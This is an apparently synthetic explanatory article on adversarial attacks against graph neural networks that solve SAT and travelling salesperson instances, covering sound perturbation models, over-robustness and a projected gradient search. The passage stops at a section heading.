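# Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Combinatorial Problems and Logical Formulas

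## Graph neural networks and the problems they are asked to solve

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep giving correct answers when someone edits its input to make it fail. Research on it began with photographs and later spread to graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that take graphs as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Many hard problems in logic and logistics can be naturally represented as graphs, and since the late 2010s researchers have trained graph neural networks to solve them. A trained network that answers such a problem, or helps to answer it, is called a learned solver. One concrete problem, such as a particular formula or set of cities, is called an instance.

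### Message passing

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier designs were variants of one scheme. Every node $v$ carries a list of numbers, its state $h_v$. In each round the node collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes a new state from the old state and the sum:

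$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\; \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ is the information attached to the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as a distance. $M$ computes the messages and $U$ computes the new state. Both are learned functions, and they may differ from round to round. After the last round, a readout function combines the states of all nodes into one output. Neither the sum nor the readout depends on the order of the nodes, so renumbering the nodes leaves the output unchanged.

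A path of three nodes, A–B–C, illustrates the mechanism. The nodes start with states 1, 0 and 0. In each round, every node sends its state to its neighbours as a message, and the update adds the incoming messages to the node's old state. After one round the states are 1, 1 and 0. C is still 0 because B was 0 when the round began. After two rounds the states are 2, 2 and 1, because the starting value of A has travelled two edges to C. A readout that sums the states gives 5. Without the edge between B and C, the states after two rounds are 2, 2 and 0, and the readout gives 4. Real networks use states of a hundred numbers or so and run for dozens of rounds, but they depend on single edges in the same way.

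### Satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem

A Boolean formula contains variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and". This form is less restrictive than it looks: as Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, note, any Boolean formula has a counterpart in conjunctive normal form that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, though it may need extra variables. The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with two clauses:

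$$\text{first clause: } v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \neg v_3 \qquad\qquad \text{second clause: } v_1 \lor v_3$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and", which joins the two clauses into one formula. Setting $v_1$ to true satisfies both clauses, whatever the other two variables are, so the formula is satisfiable. The formula $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1)$ is unsatisfiable.

Given a list of cities and the distances between them, the route version of the travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The decision version is to determine whether there is such a tour of at most a given length.

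In both SAT and the decision version, a solution is easy to check but can be hard to find. To check a truth assignment, one confirms that each clause contains a true literal. To check a tour, one adds up its distances. Such a solution is called a witness because it proves that the answer is yes. A formula with 40 variables has about a trillion possible assignments, and 20 cities allow some 60 quadrillion different tours. Algorithms can avoid trying them all, but nobody knows one that is fast on every instance.

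The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and the decision version of the travelling salesperson problem is too. The definition of NP guarantees an easily checked witness only for yes answers. No comparably short proof is known for unsatisfiable formulas in general, and a tour shows that its length is achievable but not that no shorter tour exists.

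Engineers have nonetheless built good solvers by hand. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, point out that classical SAT solvers can handle instances with millions of variables, largely because their heuristics are tuned to patterns that recur in practice. These solvers also supply the correct answers that many learned solvers are trained on.

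### A formula as a graph

A formula must be represented as a graph before a graph neural network can process it, usually as a literal-clause graph. This graph has a node for each literal and each clause, and an edge joins a literal to each clause in which it occurs. The example above has six literal nodes ($v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ and their negations) and two clause nodes. The first clause has edges to $v_1$, $v_2$ and $\neg v_3$, and the second has edges to $v_1$ and $v_3$. The literals $\neg v_1$ and $\neg v_2$ occur in neither clause, so they have no edge to a clause.

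Most learned solvers also join each literal to its negation with a different type of edge; the example has three. These negation edges are necessary because the network receives only the pattern of edges, not the names of the nodes. For example, $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1)$ is unsatisfiable and $(v_1) \land (v_2)$ is satisfiable, but without negation edges, and ignoring unused literals, both have the same graph, in which each of the two clauses is joined to a different literal. Peltonen and Wattenhofer observe that with negation edges, the unlabelled graph determines the formula up to a renaming of its variables.

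### Three learned solvers

Research on attacks developed around three systems, all introduced by 2019, and Geisler and colleagues attacked all three.

NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, introduced, outputs a yes or a no on satisfiability. It runs on the literal-clause graph with negation edges, and each round has two stages. The clauses first update their states from the literals they contain. The literals then update theirs from the clauses in which they occur and from their own negations. If $L$ and $C$ are the tables of literal and clause states and $M$ is the table that records which literal occurs in which clause, one round is

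$$C \leftarrow \mathbf{C}_u\big(C_h,\; M^{\top}\mathbf{L}_{msg}(L)\big), \qquad L \leftarrow \mathbf{L}_u\big(L_h,\; \mathrm{Flip}(L),\; M\,\mathbf{C}_{msg}(C)\big)$$

where Flip swaps the state of each literal with that of its negation, $C_h$ and $L_h$ are internal memories, and the bold symbols are small trained networks. After 26 rounds another small network turns the state of each literal into a single number, its vote, and the average vote decides the answer.

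NeuroSAT's training data already contain the difficulty that later attacks exploit. Selsam and colleagues added random clauses to a formula until a classical solver found it unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause, which made the formula satisfiable again. The two formulas form a training pair with opposite answers but differ in only one of roughly a thousand literal occurrences. The only supervision was a single bit per formula, indicating whether it was satisfiable. On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could also recover a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by sorting the literal states into two clusters. This suggests that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and predicts "unsatisfiable" by default until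 it finds one.

In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019), Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner used the same architecture only to help the classical solver MiniSat choose which variable to try next. With this help, MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT competition within the standard time limit.

Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, built a solver for the decision version of the travelling salesperson problem. Because distances belong to edges, the network keeps a state for each edge as well as each city. Each edge's state starts from its length and the target cost, and edges and cities exchange messages for 32 rounds. The network then computes a vote from each edge and averages the votes, much as in NeuroSAT. For training, the researchers placed 20 to 40 cities at random and computed the optimal cost with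 the classical solver Concorde. They used each map twice, once with a target cost 2% above the optimum, where a tour within the target exists, and once with a target 2% below it, where none does. The network classified 80% of such instances correctly. Accuracy rose to 98% when the target was 5% from the optimum and fell to 66% when it was 1% away. It also declined on maps with more cities than those in training, eventually to chance.

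ConvTSP, introduced in *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019), is designed to find the route itself. It passes the map through 30 layers of graph convolution, a form of message passing, and is trained to output, for every pair of cities, the probability that the best tour links them directly. Picking the likely links one by one would often leave a city with too many links or too few, so a separate decoding step builds the tour. Greedy search starts at one city and always follows the most probable link to an unvisited city, while beam search keeps many partial tours at once, 1,280 in this work. Decoding guarantees a valid tour but not a short one, so the measure of success is the optimality gap, the tour's extra length as a share of the shortest possible length. With beam search, the average gap was 0.01%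 for 50 cities and 1.39% for 100. Joshi and colleagues state that their method still falls short of standard solvers.

Studies still usually find that classical solvers beat learned ones. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) found that on random formulas with four literals per clause, the best classical algorithm solved 95% of the satisfiable instances and NeuroSAT 48%. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found classical solvers ahead on most of eight optimisation problems, with some wins for programs written by language models. Combining the two approaches gives mixed results. The learned guidance in *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) solved at most three more of the 400 instances in any year's SAT competition, whereas *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte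 Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) reports a clear win over state-of-the-art solvers on a hard benchmark of yes-or-no variables.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In their notation, for a picture $x$, a network $f$ and a wrong label $l$, the task is to

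$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $r$ is the change and $m$ the number of pixel values. They always found a change that was hard to see. Its direction mattered far more than its size. When the researchers covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right; on the much fainter changes computed against it, the same classifier got none right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly speak of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

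Later work mostly turns the problem round: it fixes how large the change may be and looks for the greatest damage within that limit.

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$. The condition $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ keeps the changed picture within a small ball around the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this maximisation the inner step of a training method whose outer step looks for weights that keep the worst loss low. The label $y$ is the same throughout the ball because, as Szegedy and colleagues assume explicitly, a change too small to notice does not normally alter what a picture shows. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial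 Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the phenomenon with two pictures that look identical to a human.

The formula describes a test-time attack, in which the weights are fixed after training and the attacker edits only the input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces the wrong weights. Geisler and colleagues study the test-time case.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker sees the weights and can compute how the loss changes with each part of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Geisler and colleagues make white-box attacks and note that this gives the owner of a solver a large advantage over a real adversary, who may not have the weights. An adversary without the weights can still build examples against their own network and hope that these also fool the target. When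 Szegedy and colleagues tried this with six small digit classifiers, examples made for one produced error rates of 2% to 87% on the others.

The definition used for images assumes that perturbations can be arbitrarily small and that the correct answer $y$ stays fixed within the ball, and both assumptions can fail for formulas and graphs. Edits to a formula are discrete, because a literal either occurs in a clause or does not. The smallest edit to a literal-clause graph adds or removes one edge, which can reverse the correct answer. For example, the formula $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1 \lor v_2)$ is satisfiable with both variables true, but deleting $v_2$ from the second clause leaves the contradiction $(v_1) \land (\neg v_1)$. A ball that contains even one such edit may therefore contain instances with opposite answers, in which case no fixed $y$ is correct for all of them. Cities on a map are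 a partial exception, since one can move them by arbitrarily small distances. But the best tour can still switch abruptly to a different order of cities as they move, and the answer to the decision version changes when the optimal cost crosses the target.

The definition also relies on a person being able to see that the correct answer has not changed. Someone who compares two photographs can confirm that both still show a panda, but nobody can tell at a glance that two formulas of 200 clauses are both satisfiable. Running a solver to find out means doing the hard computation that the learned solver was supposed to replace. To show that a learned solver has made a mistake, an attacker therefore needs a sound perturbation model, which allows only edits whose effect on the correct answer is provable in advance.

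## When a changed graph keeps its meaning

Researchers first had to decide which edits preserve the correct answer when they attacked graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a large graph, such as the papers in a citation network. They initially used rules of thumb about how noticeable an edit is. Combinatorial problems allow a stricter test, because an attacker can sometimes prove what the correct answer is after an edit.

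### Counting edges and preserving degrees

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, wanted edits that nobody would notice, although nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. Their starting point was a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edits allowed. For edits to edges, the budget requires

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $A'$ describes the edited graph. They argued that a budget alone might not be enough, especially if an attack needs many edits, and added a condition on degrees. The degree of a node is its number of edges. In many real networks the degrees roughly follow a power law, with many nodes that have few edges and a few nodes that have very many. Their attack, Nettack, uses a statistical test to reject edits that would visibly change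 this distribution.

Other papers proposed more properties to check. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) notes that earlier studies assumed a small budget was unnoticeable, and measures the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to nodes of similar degree. *Structack* (2021) adds a test on the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are joined by an edge. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses the degree test to keep edits unnoticeable.

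*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that an inconspicuous edit can still change the correct answer. Most nodes in real networks have few edges. In Cora, a standard citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,278 links, the average paper has 3.9 links, so four edits can cut an average paper off from all its neighbours. If a paper has only one link, two edits can replace its whole neighbourhood by removing that link and adding one to an unrelated paper. A budget for the whole graph gives even less protection, because five per cent of Cora's links is 263 edits, and the attacker may concentrate them on a handful of papers.

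Preserving the degrees does not solve the problem. An attacker can replace two edges, $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$, with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$, and every node keeps its degree. But if $i$ and $j$ are biology papers and $u$ and $v$ are physics papers, both old edges joined papers on the same subject and both new ones join papers on different subjects. Repeating this swap can turn a network in which edges tend to join papers on the same subject into one in which they do not, without changing the degree distribution. Degree assortativity also stays the same if the attacker picks edges for which $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same degree as $v$.

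### A reference classifier

To find out how often permitted edits change the correct answer, one must know the correct answer for the edited graph. Gosch and colleagues made this possible by generating their own graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random procedure that adds nodes one at a time. For each new node, the procedure

1. flips a fair coin to choose one of two classes;
2. draws a list of features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other;
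3. links the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two share a class, and with probability $q$ if they do not.

The training graphs had 1,000 nodes with 21 features each. The researchers set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%, which gives the average node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. They varied $K$, the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, which controls how well the features distinguish the classes. The best possible classifier that ignores edges is right 50.8% of the time at $K=0.1$, where the features are almost useless, and 99.3% of the time at $K=5$.

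Anyone who knows the procedure can compute how probable each class is, given a node's features and edges. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. Gosch and colleagues use it as the reference classifier $g$, and treat its choice as the true class. They then compare a network $f$ with $g$ at a node $v$, on the original graph $G$ and on a permitted edited graph $\tilde G$. Three conditions define an adversarial example, and three define its counterpart, an over-robust example:

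| | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the edit | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ (correct) | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ (correct) |
| True class after the edit | $g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$ (unchanged) | $g(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$ (changed) |
| Prediction after the edit | $f(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$ (changed) | $f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$ (unchanged) |

The condition on the original prediction excludes ordinary mistakes, which accuracy already measures. The condition on the true class makes explicit an assumption in earlier definitions. The network is wrong in both cases, either because its prediction changes after an edit that should make no difference or because its prediction stays the same after an edit that should change it.

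A network that assigns every node to the same class shows why both definitions are necessary. Its prediction never changes, so it has no adversarial examples and would get a perfect score on a conventional robustness test. But it is over-robust at every correctly classified node whose true class a permitted edit can change.

### How few edges change a class

The block model is simple enough to work out by hand how many edges it takes to change the true class. The Bayes classifier's confidence is easiest to handle as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a node's present class divided by that of the other class. If the graph has equally many nodes of each class, the log-odds are

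$$\Lambda = F + w\,(s-t), \qquad w = \ln\frac{p}{q} + \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

where $s$ is the number of neighbours in the node's present class, $t$ is the number in the other class, and $F$ is the contribution of the features. With $p=0.0063$ and $q=0.0015$, the first part of $w$ is $\ln 4.2 \approx 1.435$ and the second is about 0.005, so $w\approx 1.44$. Each added edge to the other class therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.44, which divides the odds by about 4.2. Removing an edge to the node's own class has the same effect. Gosch and colleagues proved that no other edits to the edges change the Bayes classifier's decision faster than these two.

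Consider a node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, and with features that favour neither class ($F=0$). Its log-odds are $1.44\times 2=2.88$, or about 18 to 1 in favour of its present class. The attacker now adds edges to nodes of the other class:

| Added edges | Log-odds | Odds for the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | about 18 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.44 | about 4 to 1 |
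| 2 | 0 | even |
| 3 | −1.44 | about 1 to 4 |

The third edge changes the true class, but a budget equal to the node's degree would allow four edges. A network that keeps its prediction after all four is wrong, yet a conventional test would count this as a success.

The attacker needs more edges when a node's features are informative. If the features lie at the centre of the node's class, they add $F=K^2/2$ to the log-odds. At $K=2$ this is 2, and the attacker needs four edges instead of three. At $K=5$ it is 12.5, and the attacker needs eleven.

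### How often the true class changes

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to a fixed number of nodes of the other class and checked whether the Bayes classifier changed its decision. The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which it did.

| Edges added | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
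| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as the node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, editing three edges was enough to change the true class of almost half of the nodes. These figures are for the edit that changes the true class with the fewest edges, so they do not mean that half of all three-edge edits change it. Other edits of the same size keep the true class the same, and some of those make the network misclassify the node. The same budget therefore includes both genuine adversarial examples and graphs in which the node's original class is no longer correct.

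To measure over-robustness, the researchers counted how many edits a network withstood at each node, divided by the node's degree, and averaged the result. This gives the conventional robustness $R(f)$. They then repeated the calculation but stopped counting when the true class changed, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

A value of 30% means that 30% of the measured robustness lies beyond the point where the prediction should have changed. The next table gives this share at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The first six rows are different message-passing networks. The last row is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that receives the features but no edges.

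| Network | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| SGC | 29.6% | 4.6% | – |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| GATv2 | 29.4% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 17.7% | – |
| MLP | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |

The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. These neighbours have little effect on a network's prediction, but they shift the true class as fast as any others, since $w$ does not depend on features. Edge edits cannot affect the perceptron, so its 35.6% is the most over-robustness this attack can reveal. Every graph neural network came close to that figure.

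The shares are much lower under stronger attacks such as Nettack and GR-BCD, because these usually fool a network before the true class has changed. Nettack chooses edits that fool a simplified substitute network, while GR-BCD uses the gradients of the attacked network itself. The strength of the attack also affects comparisons between methods. Label propagation, a simple method that spreads known labels along edges, appeared to be the least robust method at every $K$ under an attack that adds random edges to the other class. Once the researchers corrected for changes in the true class, it was the most robust for $K\le 0.5$. Under strong attacks, the conventional and corrected rankings largely agreed.

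The networks may be over-robust partly because they make poor use of edges. At $K=0.5$ the GCN classified 71.5% of nodes correctly, whereas label propagation reached 89.2% without using features. Applying label propagation to the GCN's output raised accuracy to 86.1% and lowered the over-robust share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%. Turning Nettack's degree test on or off had almost no effect on over-robustness in experiments on synthetic graphs with power-law degrees.

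The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows the procedure that generated them. On Cora-ML, a citation network, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar papers from one other class. For papers that originally had a single link, the median GCN prediction stayed the same after more than ten links were added. They conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but they have no reference classifier to test this. The meaning of "true class" is also unclear here, because a biology paper remains a biology paper whatever links an attacker adds. The links change only what a reader of the graph should believe about it. Even in the block model, the reference Bayes classifier gives only a best guess, and at $K=1$ it misclassifies 8.3% of nodes.

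### Sound and efficient perturbation models

Combinatorial problems do not have this uncertainty. A formula is either satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the shortest tour has a definite length. Geisler and colleagues use this to define an attack in which the correct answer may change along with the instance:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,\tilde Y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x\in \mathcal{P}(x,Y),\quad \tilde Y=h(\tilde x,x,Y)$$

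Here $x$ is the original instance, $Y$ is a known solution to it, and $\mathcal{P}(x,Y)$ is the set of edited instances that the perturbation model allows. The function $h$ takes $x$, $Y$ and an edited instance $\tilde x$, and returns a solution $\tilde Y$ to $\tilde x$. The attacker looks for the instance in $\mathcal{P}(x,Y)$ on which the network's output is furthest from $\tilde Y$.

A perturbation model is sound if $h$ provably returns a correct solution for every instance the model allows. It is efficient if $h$ does so without solving the edited instance. For example, if an edit deletes a literal that a known satisfying assignment does not need, the assignment still satisfies the formula, so $h$ can return it unchanged. Running an exact solver on each edited instance would also be sound, but not efficient. Geisler and colleagues' attacks on formulas take 500 steps per instance, so calling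 a solver at each step would quickly become impractical.

The underlying problem remains hard even when $h$ is efficient, because someone must still solve the original instance once before $h$ can extend that solution to a special set of related instances. The attack never examines edits whose effect nobody can prove, so a learned solver that withstands every edit in a sound perturbation model may still fail on other edits of the same size.

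An instance can have several equally good solutions, so the loss $\ell$ must also not penalise a network for finding a different one from $h$. The solution can change during the search, so the loss must compare the output with the current $\tilde Y$. For the travelling salesperson problem, the optimality gap meets both requirements because it compares the lengths of tours, regardless of the order of the cities. For yes-or-no problems, the attacker needs only the correct answer, and Geisler and colleagues use only edits that keep it the same.

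An attack limited to answer-preserving edits cannot expose over-robustness. NeuroSAT is trained on pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers. A network that gave both formulas in a pair the same answer would be wrong about one of them, but such an attack would never compare the two. If the perturbation model allows the answer to change and $h$ tracks that change, the loss penalises an outdated answer like any other error.

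Soundness also changes the purpose of the perturbation budget. For images, limiting the size of a change keeps the original label correct. A sound perturbation model does not need the limit for this, because every edited instance is a valid problem with a known answer, however many edits were made. Geisler and colleagues therefore treat the budget as a measure of how far test instances may move from the training data. If the network fails after many edits, the error is real but may only show that its skill does not extend to a different kind of instance. Failure after a few edits is more damaging to claims about the network's accuracy on familiar data, because the instance is still close to the kind it learned from.

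Some researchers still check results with a solver. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attacks solvers for problems with several competing objectives and scores their solutions by hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible outcomes the solutions cover. The attack lowered the scores of classical solvers as well as neural ones, so a low score may mean only that the edited instance has no better solutions. The study therefore also reports the gap between the learned solver and a conventional one on the same instance. If the conventional solver finds something better, the learned solver has missed the best solution. This check requires running the conventional solver on every instance.

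### Four kinds of guarantee

Perturbation models for combinatorial problems differ in what they guarantee about the edited instance, and so in what a failure proves.

Some edits to an instance leave its correct answer unchanged. If a network answers correctly before such an edit and incorrectly after it, the edit caused the error. Even if nobody knows the correct answer, a network that says yes before the edit and no after it must be wrong on one of the two instances. Renumbering the nodes of a graph is the simplest edit of this type. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) applied it to nine automatically written solver programs. Seven showed little change in average solution quality, but two were sensitive to the numbering or order of the input. By design, renumbering does not change a message-passing network's answer, so attacks on these networks need edits that change the graph itself.

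**The answer changes, but the attacker can track it.** Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used this guarantee to attack networks that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. If two nodes have three neighbours in common, adding an edge between them creates exactly three triangles, and there is no need to recount the rest of the graph. For a general pattern, the update after one edit is

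$$C(\tilde G)=C(G)+C(\tilde G_S)-C(G_S)$$

where $C$ is the count, and $G_S$ and $\tilde G_S$ are the parts of the old and new graphs near the edited edge. "Near" means within $d$ steps of one end of the edge, where $d$ is the greatest distance between any two nodes of the pattern.

A network can violate this guarantee by changing its output needlessly or by failing to update it. Campi and colleagues scored attacks on I²-GNN, a network designed to count such patterns, using a scale where 1 means that every attack succeeded even at the smallest budget. For triangles, the score was 0.20 when edits could change the count and 0 when they had to preserve it. Some of the gap may come from having fewer edits to choose from, since on average only about 205 of the 435 possible single edits preserved the number of triangles. For cycles of four nodes, the attacks often succeeded in both settings, with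 scores of 0.88 and 0.76.

**The best possible cost is bounded.** Sometimes the attacker cannot determine the new optimum but can prove that it is no worse than the old one. In *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) count an attack as successful if the solver's cost still rises. Suppose a solver returns a tour of length 105, then one of length 112 after an edit that cannot have lengthened the best tour. Its excess over the optimum has grown by at least 7, although neither optimum is known. This test does not measure the total excess, and it misses cases where the best tour gets shorter but the solver's tour stays the same length, because the excess grows while the cost does not.

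**The function is unchanged.** A Boolean formula or circuit computes a function that assigns true or false to every combination of inputs. Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true under exactly the same assignments. Equisatisfiability is weaker, requiring only that both formulas are satisfiable or both are unsatisfiable. For example, $(v_1)\land(v_2)$ and $(v_1)\land(\neg v_2)$ are equisatisfiable but not logically equivalent. A network that only predicts satisfiability should give the same answer for both, but one that outputs a satisfying assignment should give a different assignment for each.

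Replacing $\neg(v_1\land v_2)$ with $\neg v_1\lor\neg v_2$ preserves the function, so every question about the function keeps its answer, including how many assignments make it true. If a network's answer to such a question changes, the network has responded to how the formula is written, and the attacker can establish this without knowing the correct answer. This inference does not apply to questions about the written form. For instance, a network that predicts the number of gates in a circuit should change its output when a rewrite adds a gate.

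## Searching for the most harmful edit

A perturbation model usually allows far more edits than anyone can test. A formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses has 80 literals, so its literal-clause graph has 80 × 200 = 16,000 possible edges. There are nearly 9 quintillion ways to choose five of them to change, and the number of ways to choose fifty has 146 digits. The constraints that keep edits sound exclude some of these choices but leave far too many to try one by one, so attackers need a search method. Those who know the network's weights usually follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each part of the input.

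### Projected gradient search

Gradients require quantities that vary continuously, whereas an edge is either present or absent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, got around this by letting every possible edit take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. Geisler and colleagues adapted the method to formulas. Let $A$ be the table of literals and clauses, with $A_{ij}=1$ if literal $i$ occurs in clause $j$ and 0 otherwise. A second table $S$ of the same size records the edits, and the edited table is

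$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,S_{ij}$$

If $S_{ij}=1$, an absent literal appears or a present one disappears. If $S_{ij}=0.3$, an absent literal becomes 30% present and a present one becomes 70% present. NeuroSAT can process such a table without modification because it multiplies each message by the table entry before adding the messages, so a literal that is 30% present contributes 30% of its message to the clause.

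The search starts with $S=0$ and repeats two steps. The first moves every entry in the direction that increases the loss:

$$S \leftarrow S+\alpha\,\nabla_S\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A),y\big)$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The second step, called projection, finds the closest table whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most the budget $\Delta$. Xu and colleagues proved that this takes only a subtraction and a clipping:

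$$S_{ij} \leftarrow \min\big(1,\max(0,\;S_{ij}-\mu)\big)$$

If the clipped entries already fit the budget, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise $\mu$ is the number that makes them add up to exactly $\Delta$, and bisection finds it quickly by repeatedly halving the interval containing it. Geisler and colleagues enforce the budget with a slightly different, iterative procedure.

At the end, the attack treats the entries of $S$ as probabilities and draws several complete sets of edits from them. It then returns the set that does the most damage. In outline, the version for formulas is:

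```
S ← table of zeros
repeat 500 times:
    Ã ← A edited by the amounts in S
    S ← S + α · (gradient of the loss with respect to S)
    project S onto the budget Δ
    set to zero any entries that would make the edit unsound
S ← the table that gave the highest loss in any round
draw 19 sets of edits, using the entries of S as probabilities
add a 20th set, made of the Δ largest entries of S
return the set of edits with the highest loss
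```

Geisler and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.1 and the budget to 5% of the literal occurrences in the formula. When they attack an unsatisfiable formula by appending clauses, they add a quarter as many clauses as the formula already has, and $S$ covers only the new ones. Each round runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient. The time and memory for a round grow with $nm$, the number of variables times the number of clauses, so the total time is proportional to $nm$ times the number of rounds.

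The two-clause formula from the earlier literal-clause graph example can illustrate one round. Its first clause contains $v_1$, $v_2$ and $\neg v_3$, its second contains $v_1$ and $v_3$, and its table has six rows and two columns. Because $v_1$ alone satisfies both clauses, the formula stays satisfiable as long as the attacker does not delete $v_1$. Suppose the budget is one edit and the first gradient step gives positive values to four of the twelve entries and negative values to the rest.

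| Edit | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete $v_2$ from the first clause | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Add $\neg v_2$ to the second clause | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Delete $\neg v_3$ from the first clause | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Add $v_2$ to the second clause | 0.1 | 0 |

The positive values add up to 1.7, which exceeds the budget of 1. Subtracting $\mu=0.2$ and clipping leaves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1. In the next round, the network receives a formula with $v_2$ 40% present and $\neg v_3$ 90% present in the first clause, and $\neg v_2$ 30% present in the second.

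If the search ended here, each draw would include or omit the three remaining edits independently. It would have a 51% chance of containing exactly one edit and a 25% chance of containing none. The other draws would contain two or three edits and exceed the budget, so the attack would discard them. The most probable edit, deleting $v_2$, is not necessarily the most harmful. If adding $\neg v_2$ raises the loss more, the attack returns that edit if at least one of the 19 draws contains it alone, which has an 89% chance of happening.

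### When the relaxed loss misleads

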